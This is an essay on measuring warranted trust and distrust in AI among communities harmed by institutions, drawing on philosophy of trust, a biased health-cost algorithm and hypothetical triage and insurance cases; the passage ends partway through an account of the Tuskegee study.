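# Measuring warranted trust in AI among communities harmed by institutions

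## Trust, distrust and trustworthiness in AI evaluation

Researchers and companies that evaluate artificial intelligence (AI) often ask people how much they trust a system, or count how often they go along with it, and treat a higher number as a better result. An evaluator measuring warranted trust instead asks whether people's trust or distrust comes from how trustworthy the system and its operators actually are towards them. This matters most for communities that hospitals, states or researchers have harmed, because their distrust may well be correct.

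Suppose a hospital introduces an AI triage tool, software that ranks emergency patients by how urgently they need care. Patients may ask a nurse to rank them instead. In one community 80% of patients accept the tool, and in another 60% do. The hospital must decide whether the lower rate is a problem with the patients or with the hospital. If the tool ranks both communities equally well, the patients who refuse it may be waiting longer for no benefit, and a better explanation might help them. If the tool underrates how ill the second community's patients are, 60% is too high, and a campaign that raised it to 80% would expose more of them to being ranked too low. The acceptance rates are consistent with both possibilities, so the hospital can only tell which is true by examining how the tool performs for each community and how the hospital itself treats them.

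### Attitudes, behaviour and what deserves trust

Much of the research on trust in AI takes its definition from *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of how people work with autopilots, factory controllers and similar machinery. Lee and See define trust as an attitude, roughly the expectation that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the system's output, whatever the person thinks of it. They borrow from social psychology a chain in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions become behaviour if circumstances allow. Circumstances often don't allow it. For example, an operator may trust a controller completely but have no time to switch it on.

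People can also rely on AI more than their stated trust suggests. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) describes a cross-cultural study whose participants said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, yet revised their judgements by similar amounts after advice from either.

The hospital counted acceptance, which means agreeing or not objecting to a system's use. A patient may accept the triage tool because she trusts it, because the nurse's queue is long, or because she doesn't want to seem difficult. Stated trust and acceptance rates both measure raw trust, which is how much trust there is, regardless of how much the system deserves.

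How much trust the system deserves depends on its trustworthiness, the capacity and commitment of a system and its operators to do what a given person needs of them. People judge this from the outside and can be wrong. Everett and colleagues point out that a system can be trustworthy without seeming so, and the reverse. Trustworthiness can also differ from person to person. The philosopher Jason D'Cruz, in *Trust and Distrust* (2020), credits a colleague with the example of a racist police officer whom one person has reason to distrust in all his dealings with her, but not in his dealings with someone of his own race. The officer has no single level of trustworthiness, and a triage tool may not either.

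Evaluations can easily overlook commitment because capacity is much easier to test. Lee and See write that people base trust in a machine on its performance (what it does), its process (how it does it) and its purpose (why someone built it). A community with bad memories of a hospital may accept the accuracy figures for its AI system and still doubt the system's purpose. More accuracy figures would not address that doubt. Lee and See cite a similar finding from organisational research, that procedures that demonstrate reliability may fail to win trust when people are worried about values.

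### Why distrust is more than missing trust

Distrust is a belief that the other party may act against one's interests. A person cannot both trust and distrust someone on the same matter, but can easily do neither, so philosophers call the two attitudes contraries rather than contradictories. D'Cruz, for example, neither trusts nor distrusts his colleagues as financial planners, because he has no evidence about them in that role.

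On the philosopher Katherine Hawley's account, which D'Cruz discusses, to distrust someone is to believe that they have a commitment and yet not rely on them to meet it. Hawley observed that she doesn't rely on her colleagues to buy her champagne next Friday, but that it would be offensive to say she distrusts them, since they never undertook to buy any. D'Cruz doubts that this account is quite enough. A financier who has bet on borrowers defaulting believes they have a commitment and expects them to break it, but "distrust" seems the wrong word when their failure makes him money. D'Cruz suggests that distrust is perhaps essentially defensive, a response to someone as a threat.

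That suggestion fits the hospital rather well. One patient declines the tool because she has never heard of it and wants to wait and see. Another declines because she thinks the hospital will use it to push people like her down the list. Both are among the 40% who refused, but they probably need different things from the hospital. A track record might satisfy the first patient, while the second has a grievance, or at least a suspicion, about the people running the tool.

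The engineering literature uses "distrust" differently. Lee and See define it as trust that falls short of what the automation can do. By that definition, distrust is always a mistake, and someone who correctly sees that a system works against her has well-calibrated low trust rather than distrust. Later authors tend to call the mistake of trusting a system too little "undertrust". In *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education*, Haritz, Krone and Liebig (2026) apply the term to rejecting a safe and reliable system, and propose better teaching about machine learning as a remedy.

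"Undertrust" is a fine name for an error, but it becomes a problem when an evaluator applies it to a low trust score without having checked the system. In *How Much Trust is Enough*, Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues (2026) surveyed people about police facial recognition and biometric payments. They label the bottom of their trust scale "undertrust" before anyone has established how much trust either system deserves, though they add that such scores may also point to problems with the system. An evaluator who ignores that possibility is using deficit framing, which treats a group's distrust as a fault in the group that someone should correct.

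### Trust and distrust at the same time

A person can trust and distrust the same system at once, on different matters. A patient might trust the triage tool to recognise a heart attack but distrust the hospital to keep her records from her insurer. Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues (2025), in *Healthy distrust in AI systems*, think it is often right to trust a system on the tasks its developers trained it for and distrust it on other tasks.

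The stronger idea, that trust and distrust are separate dimensions and a person can be high or low on both, goes back in management research to *Trust and distrust* (Lewicki, McAllister and Bies, 1998). The evidence for it is mixed. In *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024), 1,485 people in the United States watched videos of chatbots and automated cars behaving well or badly, then completed the field's most common trust questionnaire. The questionnaire's designers had treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of one scale, but a model with two separate factors fitted the answers better. The two scores still correlated at −0.70, so either one accounts for about half of the variation in the other. Some of the separation may also come from wording, since all the trust items are positive statements and all the distrust items are negative ones.

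*Understanding the Practices, Perceptions, and (Dis)Trust of Generative AI among Instructors* (2025) reports a similar two-factor pattern in 178 responses from university teachers, some of whom scored above the median on both trust and distrust. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because splitting two scales at their medians will nearly always put some people above both. The trust items also covered different topics, such as efficiency and personalised learning, from the distrust items, which covered misinformation and the decay of students' skills, so agreeing with both sets does not show ambivalence about any one thing.

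In *Trust and distrust*, Saunders, Dietz and Thornhill (2014) asked 56 employees of two organisations to sort cards describing their feelings at work. They found little evidence that trust and distrust exist side by side, which counts against the strong view. However, their interviews suggested that the two involve different expectations, and that managers may need different measures to reduce distrust than to build trust.

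So there is little support for the claim that a person can fully trust and fully distrust on the same matter. Evaluation needs only the weaker claim that a person can trust one thing and distrust another. A single score that averages a patient's confidence in the software with her suspicion of the hospital can make her look indifferent. Yet Scharowski and colleagues cite one estimate that only 6% of papers on human interaction with AI measure distrust.

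### Users and decision subjects

Most trust studies are about users, who see a system's output and choose whether to act on it. Decision subjects are the people an AI-assisted decision is about, and they may have no say in whether the system is used. Paaßen and colleagues explain the difference using the sociologist Niklas Luhmann's distinction between risk, a possible harm that follows from one's own decision, and danger, a possible harm that comes from outside. A sixteenth-century sailor who chooses to cross the Atlantic takes the risk of meeting pirates, while for an enslaved man forced aboard the same ship, the pirates are a danger. Similarly, an official who adopts a scoring system takes a risk, while the people the official scores with it are in danger.

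Luhmann thought that only risk calls for trust, and Paaßen and colleagues conclude that it makes no sense to expect people who can't avoid AI to trust it, though they can be critical of the institutions that use it. That may go too far, since people do form attitudes towards things they can't avoid, and D'Cruz notes that we often have to rely on those we distrust. But measurement must still distinguish people who can refuse from those who can't, because the compliance of those who can't carries no information about their trust. If the hospital withdrew the option of seeing a nurse, acceptance would rise to 100% in both communities without any patient trusting the tool more.

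### The model, the developer, the deployer and the regulator

Even a patient with a free choice may be judging the company that developed the tool, the hospital that deploys it or the regulator that allowed it onto the market, rather than the software itself. Paaßen and colleagues imagine a health insurer that sets premiums using a system that predicts a person's future illnesses. Independent agencies have certified that the system meets every requirement one could list. Customers would have reason to distrust it even if its predictions were sound, because the insurer profits from overestimating their risk, and improving the model would not remove that reason.

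People can sometimes distinguish between such objects of trust. Lee and See report experiments in which a fault in one automatic controller lowered operators' trust in that controller but not in similar, independent ones. They also cite evidence that employees' trust in a supervisor depends on the supervisor's ability, integrity and benevolence, while their trust in the organisation depends more on whether they feel it supports them and treats them justly. Distrust seems harder to contain. In D'Cruz's analysis, doubts about someone's competence may stay within one line of work, but doubts about their goodwill tend to spread. If that holds for institutions, a community that distrusts a hospital will probably also distrust the software it buys.

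Ashwin, Agnew and colleagues (2021), organisers of the group Queer in AI, argue in *Rebuilding Trust* that researchers, corporations and governments have long excluded marginalised groups from developing and overseeing technology. The questionnaire that Beltrão and colleagues use has separate items on "structural assurance", the belief that legal or other safeguards stand behind a technology. Asking only "Do you trust the tool?" would not separate this belief from trust in the tool itself. Some philosophers would add that the question is confused, since one can rely on a machine but can trust only people. Everett and colleagues reply that people still treat AI as something they can trust. They also relay a warning that talk of trustworthy AI may shift responsibility from developers to their products.

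### Where calibrated trust came from

The idea that trust should match what a system deserves comes from research on operators of automation. Earlier researchers had written about calibration, but later work on AI adopted Lee and See's version, in which the level of trust matches the system's capabilities. Lee and See described both excessive and insufficient trust. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let a malfunctioning navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours until they ran aground, while operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. They advised designers to aim for "appropriate trust not greater trust". This broke with the promotion of adoption, which treats every refusal as a loss, because refusing a bad system is a success under calibration. The problem was simpler in this setting, though, because an operator has training,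 can often watch the machine perform, and wants much the same thing as its owner, such as keeping the ship from running aground. A decision subject can count on none of this, so for her a measure of capability alone leaves out the operators' commitment.

### Institutional harm and two disputed claims

Institutional harm is injury that an organisation does to a group it has power over, through policy, practice or neglect. In its Tuskegee study (1932–1972), the US Public Health Service withheld treatment from hundreds of Black men with syphilis. The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare-benefit fraud, with the help of a risk model that counted foreign nationality against them. Police in the United States frequently stop young Black men. The philosopher Karen Jones, quoted by D'Cruz, writes that "by doing nothing at all they are taken to be signaling untrustworthiness".

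In that last case, the institution distrusts the community, and software can extend that distrust. Paaßen and colleagues cite US criminal justice software that gave Black people unjustifiably high risk scores. The central argument of *Humble Machines* (2022) is that the public has good reason to distrust AI that may treat trustworthy people as untrustworthy.

Researchers disagree about whether evaluation should aim at warranted trust, meaning trust that is caused by trustworthiness and would change if trustworthiness did. Few defend blind trust as a goal. But aiming at warranted trust requires someone to first measure trustworthiness towards each group, and this will often be the organisation under suspicion. More fundamentally, Everett and colleagues question whether even well-calibrated trust in AI is desirable if it means, for example, that software replaces teachers.

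The other claim is that justified distrust, distrust that is reasonable on the evidence a person has, is itself evidence about institutions. Critics can object that distrust may outlast its cause. Lee and See describe findings that early unreliability keeps trust low after a system has improved, and people who avoid a system never see it get better. Distrust may also harm the people who hold it. *Trust in AI* (2024), a review that treats distrust largely as something to manage, calls for research into whether the harms of distrust fall equally on different groups. If the triage tool is faster and fair, the second community waits longer than it needs to because of its caution.

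A hospital could accept the first of these claims and reject the second by auditing its tool for each community and then treating any remaining distrust as noise.

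## When trust or distrust is warranted

A hospital that audits its triage tool and treats any remaining distrust as noise has asked only whether its patients are right about the tool, not what caused their distrust or whether they had good reason for it. The answers can differ, because a patient can have excellent reasons for a mistaken view of the tool or hold a correct view by luck.

### Trust in a contract

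*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) bases its definitions on trust between people, which means making oneself vulnerable to someone in the belief that they will look after one's interests. People trust so that they can anticipate how others will behave when something is at stake, so trust requires perceived risk. The person must think that a bad outcome is possible and must mind if it happens. A loan officer can trust an AI credit score because a wrong score may leave her with a borrower who defaults. If she thinks the score makes no difference, she can neither trust nor distrust it, even if she reports doing so on a survey.

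Jacovi and colleagues think it is too crude to say, as AI researchers usually do, that the loan officer expects the score to be correct. Suppose a model that predicts which applicants will repay is right for 90% of one group and 10% of another group of the same size. Overall it is right half the time, no better than a coin toss, but once the loan officer knows the pattern, she can trust it on the first group. Such a pattern can also work against a patient. If a hospital reports only the overall accuracy of its triage tool, she doesn't know how often the tool is right about people like her.

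Jacovi and colleagues therefore make all trust in AI relative to a contract, a specific behaviour that the person expects, whether or not anyone has written it down. Accuracy is one possible contract. The European Commission's guidelines for trustworthy AI suggest others, such as protecting privacy, avoiding unfair bias and ensuring redress. For a given person, model and contract, the definitions are:

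- The model is trustworthy to the contract if it is capable of keeping it.
- The person trusts the model to keep the contract if she perceives it as trustworthy to that contract and accepts vulnerability to what it does.
- She distrusts the model if she perceives it as not trustworthy to the contract and for that reason doesn't accept the vulnerability.
- Her trust is warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes it. It must be possible, at least in theory, to change her trust by changing the model's ability to keep the contract.
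- Her distrust is warranted if the model's lack of trustworthiness causes it.

Their main example is a polished interface. Companies with large budgets tend to build both good models and good-looking interfaces, so a user who trusts a model's predictions because of its interface may well be trusting a good model. But her trust is unwarranted even if the model never fails, because it would stay the same if engineers secretly damaged the model and left the interface alone. Jacovi and colleagues cite a study of clinical software in which the interface could raise doctors' confidence in a tool without significantly raising their accuracy. Their definition also suggests an experiment in which researchers change a model and see whether users' trust changes accordingly.

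A patient can rarely inspect a triage model, so something else has to connect its quality to her trust. Jacovi and colleagues distinguish intrinsic trust, in which a person follows the model's reasoning and recognises it as good, from extrinsic trust, in which she judges the model by its behaviour. Most patients can't be expected to form intrinsic trust, because they have no settled view of how software should weigh blood pressure against chest pain. Extrinsic trust can come from a track record, from a test on known cases or from an expert who has examined the model.

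Tests and expert opinions can both fail to help patients from communities that institutions have harmed. A test helps only if the test cases resemble the patient's own. *Trust in Medical Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a patient from an ethnic minority who is justified in distrusting a diagnostic tool because she knows that its developers trained it only on other populations. An expert's opinion helps only if the patient trusts the expert, which Jacovi and colleagues point out is a matter of trust between people. In a hospital, the expert is usually an employee, so a patient who distrusts the hospital may have no good way of learning that its tool is sound.

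### Calibrated, warranted and justified

Jacovi and colleagues use "warranted" to mean roughly the same as "calibrated", the older standard under which the level of trust matches the level of trustworthiness. Ferrario and Loi, in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI* (2022), noticed that the two can differ. If trust and trustworthiness both come in degrees, a causal link between them doesn't determine how much trust there should be. Suppose a patient believes that a tool ranks 95% of patients correctly when the true figure is 80%. The tool then deteriorates to 60%, and her estimate falls to 75%. Her trust is warranted because it follows the tool's quality, but it is 15 points too high both times. Conversely, if the user who was charmed by the interface trusts a model that happens to be exactly as good as she believes, her trust is calibrated but not warranted.

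Trust or distrust is justified if it is reasonable given the evidence the person has. Jacovi and colleagues report that sociologists use "justified" differently, to mean trust that was not betrayed. That makes justification depend on how things turn out, which seems wrong. Lending money to a fraudster with expertly forged references may be reasonable, while lending to a stranger on a whim is reckless even if the stranger repays the loan.

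*Trust in Medical Artificial Intelligence* sorts cases by whether the person trusts or distrusts, whether the physician or system deserves trust, and whether the person's reasons are good. The trust or distrust is both deserved and held for good reasons in only two of the eight possible combinations. A patient may trust an excellent physician merely because he is a distant friend of her sister-in-law. Another may distrust a sound AI system because of antisemitic beliefs about the head of the company that made it. Trusting the excellent physician does the first patient no harm, but according to the article, someone who trusts for reasons like hers is likely to trust a charlatan for the same reasons.

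Justification for trust or distrust depends on evidence, so it can differ between people who face the same tool. Ferrario and Loi describe a physician who compares an AI system's diagnoses with the ones she would have made herself. After a few hundred cases, she may have excellent grounds for trusting it. Each of her patients has seen the system handle only their own case, and often can't tell whether it got that case right. So the physician could be justified in trusting the system while a patient is justified in distrusting it.

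### A patient whose family the hospital deceived

Suppose that years ago a hospital entered a patient's father into a drug trial without telling him. The hospital has now installed a triage tool that ranks people from her community as accurately as it ranks everyone else, but nobody has given her evidence of this that she can check. She thinks the hospital will use the tool to push people like her down the queue, so she asks for a nurse to triage her instead.

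Her distrust is justified. The hospital has used her family for its own purposes before, and it chose both the tool and the accuracy figures it publishes. But if she distrusts the tool itself, and the contract is "rank patients by medical need", her distrust isn't calibrated, because the tool does rank patients that way. Her distrust also isn't warranted, because it was caused by something the hospital did before the tool existed, and she would distrust the tool just as much if engineers made it better or worse.

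The object of her distrust can also be the hospital, with "tell patients the truth about what we are doing to them" as the contract. If the hospital still conceals things when it suits, her distrust is calibrated. Whether it is warranted is harder to say. Jacovi and colleagues class trust that rests on an AI system's developer as trust between people, and think the question of its warrant is "ill-defined" because human conduct mixes ability, intention and luck. For example, someone who is able and willing to keep a promise may catch a cold and fail, and it is unclear whether that makes him untrustworthy. They also treat each interaction as a "clean slate" and leave people's earlier experiences of trust and betrayal to future work, but a community with a long history with a hospital bases its trust or distrust mostly on those experiences.

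Luck seems a smaller problem for institutions, though. A hospital's consent rules and complaints procedure persist from one patient to the next, so someone could change them and see whether patients' distrust changed too. To cover institutions, the definition needs to specify the time at which trustworthiness is judged. Had the hospital been honest with her father, the patient probably wouldn't distrust it today, so its past untrustworthiness did cause her distrust. But if the hospital had reformed last year and nobody had told her, or she had heard it only from the hospital's press office, she would distrust it as much as ever. Her distrust is a warranted response to the hospital as it was, but it is a warranted response to the hospital as it is now only if credible news of a change would reach her.

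| What she distrusts, and the contract | Calibrated? | Warranted? | Justified? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool, to rank patients by medical need | No | No | Yes |
| The hospital, still deceptive, to tell patients the truth | Yes | Yes, if credible news of reform would reach her | Yes |
| The hospital, quietly reformed, to tell patients the truth | No | Only as a response to its past conduct | Yes, until she has good evidence of the reform |

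If the hospital has quietly reformed, it can correct the mismatch much more easily than she can, for example by letting people she trusts examine its records.

Patients seldom meet a triage tool by itself. They meet a nurse who reads its ranking and may overrule it, so they can also trust or distrust the tool and nurse together, as distinct from the tool alone or the hospital. Ferrario and Loi call this combination the "AI-user dyad" and argue that it is what the public has to trust, which includes trusting the user not to trust the AI completely. If nurses overrule the tool more often to the disadvantage of one community, distrust of the combination is calibrated even though the tool is sound, and an audit of the software alone would miss the problem.

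### What trustworthiness requires beyond accuracy

Jacovi and colleagues can equate a model's trustworthiness with its capability. Capability isn't enough to make a hospital trustworthy, because a hospital may be able to rank patients fairly and still not do it. Philosophers have several accounts of what else a trustworthy party needs, and each implies a contract that accuracy figures don't cover.

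In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier argues that trusting people means counting on their goodwill, whereas relying on them can mean counting on their fear, greed or habits. She imagines a shop where somebody has poisoned food on the shelves. Customers with nowhere else to go still buy food there, and they may rely on the new security guards to frighten off poisoners, but they have stopped trusting the people around them. Broken trust feels like betrayal because we were counting on the other person's goodwill. Immanuel Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock, and they would have been disappointed if he had slept in one day, but he wouldn't have betrayed them. In a hospital, Baier's contract might be "don't take advantage of my being at your mercy".

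Baier does not think goodwill is enough to make someone trustworthy. She analyses trust as leaving something one cares about in another person's care, with some discretion over how to look after it, and a person can fail by exceeding that discretion. A babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple has acted in an untrustworthy way, even if he meant well. So has a hospital that reuses triage records for a purpose its patients never agreed to, even if the purpose is good.

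Baier also proposes a moral test, under which a trust relationship is decent only if it could survive each side knowing what the other relies on to keep it going. If a husband relies on his wife's fear of him to keep her trustworthy, their relationship fails the test, because once she realises this she has reason to work against him. By this test, a high acceptance rate is not enough to show success. If patients accept a tool only because they don't know how it ranks them, they would stop accepting it once they learned how, and Baier would call the relationship corrupt.

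Baier's essay also raises a difficulty for the whole idea of contracts, because she admits that some distrust isn't about any particular thing. Where relationships are systematically unjust, it may be unwise to entrust anything to people whose interests oppose one's own, and she writes that "women, proletarians, and ex-slaves cannot ignore the virtues of watchful distrust". A person in that position hasn't reached her distrust by considering each contract in turn, so she may accurately tell an evaluator that she expects a hospital to break all of them.

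According to Cook's summary in *Trust in Society*, the political theorist Russell Hardin held that A trusts B to do X when A believes that B has some reason to take A's interests into account. B might care about A, or might want their relationship to continue. Hardin called this "encapsulated interest", meaning roughly that B counts A's interests among B's own. This account directs attention to incentives. A hospital that would lose money or patients by treating a community badly has a reason to treat it well. The only hospital in a poor district has less reason, so its patients may have grounds for distrust even if nobody there wishes them harm. One weakness of Hardin's definition is that it excludes conduct motivated purely by duty, which is how many people would describe the work of a good nurse.

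Hawley defined distrust in terms of commitment and thought that neither goodwill nor interests could explain it. Tallant (2022), in *Trusting What Ought to Happen*, recounts her counterexample to Hardin, in which an honourable opponent campaigns to have her imprisoned for crimes she didn't commit. Hawley knows that he bears her ill will and can't rely on him for help, but she needn't distrust him, because he is honest and open about what he is doing. On her account, trust and distrust both involve believing that someone has a commitment, but trust also involves relying on them to meet it. The commitment may be unspoken, and it may come with a role. The contract is therefore "do what you have undertaken to do", and a hospital undertakes many things by opening an emergency department.

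Hawley thought that a moral obligation without a commitment isn't enough to make trust or distrust appropriate. If two armed strangers meet in the desert in the Wild West, where everyone knows there are no rules, each ought not to shoot the other, but neither has promised anything, so in her view neither trust nor distrust is appropriate. She also insisted that meeting commitments takes competence. *(Un)trustworthiness and (In)competence* (Hawley, 2015) describes a very nice person who can't refuse a request, takes on too much and misses deadlines. Such a person is untrustworthy without being dishonest, and so is a hospital that promises everyone shorter waits through software it has barely tested. Hawley found a similar distinction in the philosopher Meena Krishnamurthy's work on Martin Luther King, who distrusted some people for their determined anti-Black sentiment and others because they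 meant well but were ineffective.

The commitment account wrongly counts some people as trusting when they merely have no alternative. Tallant imagines a woman who has ordered food for an important dinner and learns, too late to change her plans, that the company is hopeless. She still relies on the company and believes it has a commitment to deliver, so by Hawley's definition she trusts it, though she plainly doesn't. Patients with only one hospital are normally in this position. De Proost and Pozzi (2024), in *Why we should talk about institutional (dis)trustworthiness and medical machine learning*, relay a similar criticism from the philosophers Demir-Doğuoğlu and McLeod, who argue that avoiding the people one distrusts takes social power. Black patients in the United States who expect worse treatment because of racial bias still have to see a doctor when they are ill. Jacovi and colleagues'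 definition has the same fault, because it counts a person as distrusting a system only if she refuses to be vulnerable to it. Defining distrust as a belief, whatever the person then has to do, avoids the problem.

De Proost and Pozzi make a further change by arguing that people can properly distrust an institution for lacking a commitment it ought to have. Hawley's account would imply that distrust is out of place when a patient has reason to believe the healthcare system was never committed to caring properly for people like her. De Proost and Pozzi seem right to reject this, since a public hospital shouldn't be able to escape distrust by promising some people nothing. Tallant's account would help here, because he replaces the commitment with a belief about what the other party *ought* to do. But he also holds that distrust requires uncertainty, so someone who is sure the other party will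 let her down merely lacks trust. Oddly, this implies that the patients most certain of bad treatment don't distrust the hospital at all.

De Proost and Pozzi call the resulting property of the institution "institutional distrustworthiness", as distinct from the distrust felt by people who deal with it. They think opacity makes an institution more distrustworthy, and give the example of NarxCare, software used in the United States to estimate a patient's risk of misusing opioids. Patients have no effective way to clear their records or find out what raised their score, and doctors may believe the score over the patient. A patient therefore can't contest an error, and may come to doubt that the clinic is committed to treating her pain.

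The philosopher Onora O'Neill is more concerned with when to give trust than with what it is. In her talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, she says that "More trust is not an intelligent aim in this life" and gives the investors who handed their savings to the fraudster Bernard Madoff as an example of too much trust. She would rather people placed and refused trust intelligently. To do this, they need some sense of others' "competence, honesty and reliability in the relevant matters", a phrase that *O'Neill 1*, a document from the UK's national assessment of university research (REF), takes from her work. O'Neill's contract is something like an obligation to give people what they need to judge you. A hospital could be accurate, well-meaning and true to its word and still break this contract by publishing nothing that an outsider could check. In her Reith Lectures, O'Neill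 argued that people need trust precisely because guarantees are always incomplete, so they will sometimes misplace it.

### Whether anyone can trust a machine

Most of these contracts assume a party with motives, and software has none. Some philosophers conclude that talk of trustworthy AI is a category mistake. Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023), in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*, set out the argument in steps:

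1. Something is trustworthy only if it has the right motivations or goodwill towards the person who trusts it, or adheres to moral obligations towards her.
2. AI systems have no motivations, goodwill or moral obligations.
3. Therefore AI systems can't be trustworthy.

The conclusion is that AI systems can be neither trustworthy nor untrustworthy, just as numbers can't have colours. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who sat on the expert group that wrote the European Commission's guidelines for trustworthy AI, called their guiding idea "conceptual nonsense".

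One way out is to reject the first step and treat trust as purely practical. Ferrario and Loi describe trust as reliance without monitoring, so that a physician trusts a system once she stops checking its work. This definition applies easily to machines, but it leaves out betrayal, which is what many harmed communities are talking about. Jacovi and colleagues reply that people do attribute intentions to AI systems, which makes their attitude more than reliance. That is probably true of how people think, but it doesn't show that the attitude is appropriate. Zanotti and colleagues would keep the word "trust" but treat trust in AI as distinct from trust between people, with a meaning that captures the values involved in designing and using a system.

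Patients who distrust an AI triage tool can coherently direct that distrust at the people and institutions behind it, such as a hospital board, because these have motives even if the tool does not. Someone chose what the tool predicts, someone bought it, and someone decides what happens to the patients it ranks last.

According to Bennett's *Trusting groups* (2023), Hawley was sceptical about trust in groups, mainly because she thought the distinction between trust and reliance didn't carry over to them. In a passage that De Proost and Pozzi quote, Hawley accepts that fighting injustice means dealing with structural problems, but says we can do this without distinguishing a trustworthy group from a merely reliable one. De Proost and Pozzi side with the philosopher Miranda Fricker, who argues that when someone arrives at an emergency department with a broken leg, the staff respond to her dependence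 on them because the service is committed to giving care. Some institutional failures make sense only if we look at the institution's ethos and at the people it has betrayed.

Fricker's position is stronger, at least where there has been harm. Two hospitals might use triage tools that underrate the same community's medical needs by the same amount. In one, a software fault caused the error and nobody knew. In the other, managers knew and kept using the tool because replacing it was expensive. The tools are equally unreliable, but the second hospital owes its patients much more than a repair, and they have much more reason than the first hospital's patients to worry about what their hospital will do next.

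### An algorithm that predicted cost when patients needed it to predict illness

Health systems in the United States use commercial algorithms to identify patients with complex needs and offer them extra help. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found that one widely used algorithm gave Black patients lower risk scores than equally sick white patients. This happened because the algorithm predicted how much a patient's care would cost, as a stand-in for how much care the patient needed. Black patients had less access to care, so health systems spent less on them than on white patients with the same needs, and the algorithm scored them as healthier than they were.

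According to *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, correcting the disparity would have raised the proportion of patients receiving extra help who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%. These figures describe one algorithm as it worked before 2019 and don't show how such products perform now.

De Proost and Pozzi quote a news report in which the study's researchers speculated that Black patients had less access to care because of systemic racism, with effects ranging from distrust of the healthcare system to direct discrimination by providers. In a commentary on the study, the sociologist Ruha Benjamin argued that the issue was the medical industry's lack of trustworthiness rather than a "lack of trust" among Black patients.

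The case shows why an evaluator has to specify the contract. An algorithm can fulfil a contract to predict cost while breaking a contract to find the patients who most need help. A hospital that checked its scores against its own spending could have found them accurate and concluded that any patient who distrusted the programme was mistaken.

Suppose that in 2018 a Black patient did distrust the algorithm, because doctors had been brushing off her symptoms for years. Her experience justified her distrust, and it was calibrated, since the programme was indeed likely to pass her over. But if the object of her distrust was the algorithm, it apparently wasn't warranted, because she would have distrusted the algorithm just as much if its developers had switched the target from cost to illness overnight without her knowing. Unequal care produced both her distrust and the algorithm's error, much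 as a large budget produced both the good screen and the good model in the example of the polished interface.

Unlike a budget, though, unequal care is what makes a health system untrustworthy towards this patient. Had the system treated her as well as its white patients, she would have had less reason to distrust it, and its spending records would have been a less misleading basis for the algorithm. Her distrust of the health system was therefore warranted, and for the same reason it was a fairly good guide to an algorithm that had learned from the system's behaviour. But she would have distrusted a fair algorithm from the same hospital just as much, so her distrust could suggest that something was wrong but not that the fault lay in the choice of target.

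This verdict holds even if nobody wished Black patients harm. The programme existed to find people who needed help. Hawley's account treats that as a commitment, and people can fail to meet a commitment through incompetence. The result is harsher on Baier's test, because a patient who learned that her place depended on how much the hospital expected to spend on her would have good reason to stop cooperating with the programme.

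### An accurate score in an insurer's hands

More accurate predictions of illness would have helped the patients the cost algorithm passed over. But greater accuracy would not help everyone in the case Paaßen and colleagues imagine, where a health insurer uses a certified score of future illness to raise premiums or refuse cover.

A hypothetical insurer has 100 customers, of whom 80 will each need about $1,000 of care a year and 20 will each need about $6,000. The total is $200,000, so if the insurer can't tell its customers apart, it must charge everyone $2,000 to break even. With a score that predicts each customer's costs perfectly, it can charge the healthier customers $1,000 and the sicker ones $6,000. If the developers then made the score less accurate, premiums would move back towards $2,000 and the sicker customers would be better off.

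If the contract is "predict my future illness", all 100 customers can have warranted trust in the score, provided that the certifiers tested it properly and would have refused to certify a bad one. If the contract is "don't use what you know about my health against me", the 20 should distrust the insurer, while the 80 have little to fear for now. The distrust of those 20 would be warranted as well as calibrated if it would fade once a regulator banned insurers from using such scores to set prices.

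People could dispute whether the insurer ever entered into that second contract. An insurer that announces that it prices by risk resembles Hawley's honourable opponent. It acts against the sicker customers' interests, but openly and without breaking a promise, so on Hawley's account they can resent it without distrusting it. De Proost and Pozzi's amendment gives a different answer if health insurance *ought* to involve a commitment to people who become ill. That disagreement is about what health insurance is for, so no audit of the score could resolve it. Hardin's account gives a simpler answer, because the insurer has no reason to preserve its relationship with a customer who will cost it more than she pays.

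Paaßen and colleagues give three reasons for this kind of careful and justified stance, which they call "healthy distrust", but the reasons don't all support the same attitude. The insurer's incentive to overestimate risk justifies distrust, although that distrust isn't calibrated if the insurer's estimates are honest. Customers also can't see how the score works, which by itself seems a reason to withhold trust rather than to suspect the insurer. The third reason is that a machine should never make decisions with such high stakes. This is a moral objection to the practice, which a customer could hold even if she trusted the insurer completely. No improvement in the score or the insurer's conduct would answer it, so it can't be warranted distrust in Jacovi and colleagues' sense.

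## How institutional harm produces medical mistrust

Distrust is warranted only if untrustworthiness caused it, so calling a community's distrust warranted is a claim about cause. Researchers have tested such claims in health care, where "medical mistrust" means suspicion that doctors or health institutions act against one's interests. Many studies find that people with more medical mistrust stay away from doctors. *Tuskegee and the Health of Black Men* (Alsan and Wanamaker, 2016) cites a survey of 600 Black men at barbershops across the United States. Medical mistrust was associated with two to three times the odds of delaying check-ups and screening for blood pressure and cholesterol.

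Surveys like this can't show what caused the mistrust, or even that mistrust kept the men away. A man with a dismissive doctor may both mistrust the doctor and see little point in going back. Economists have therefore looked for natural experiments, in which an outside event affects one group much more than another, otherwise similar group. If the two groups' outcomes followed parallel trends before the event and diverged after it, the event is a likely cause of the divergence.

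### The Tuskegee disclosure of 1972

The US Public Health Service recruited about 600 poor Black men, around two-thirds of whom had syphilis, for its Tuskegee study in Macon County, Alabama. Penicillin became the standard treatment in the mid-1940s, but staff continued to observe the untreated disease until 1972 and discouraged the men from seeing other doctors. Most of the men believed they were receiving treatment. In one letter, staff urged them to come in for a spinal tap, often a painful procedure, by presenting it as their last chance for a second examination.

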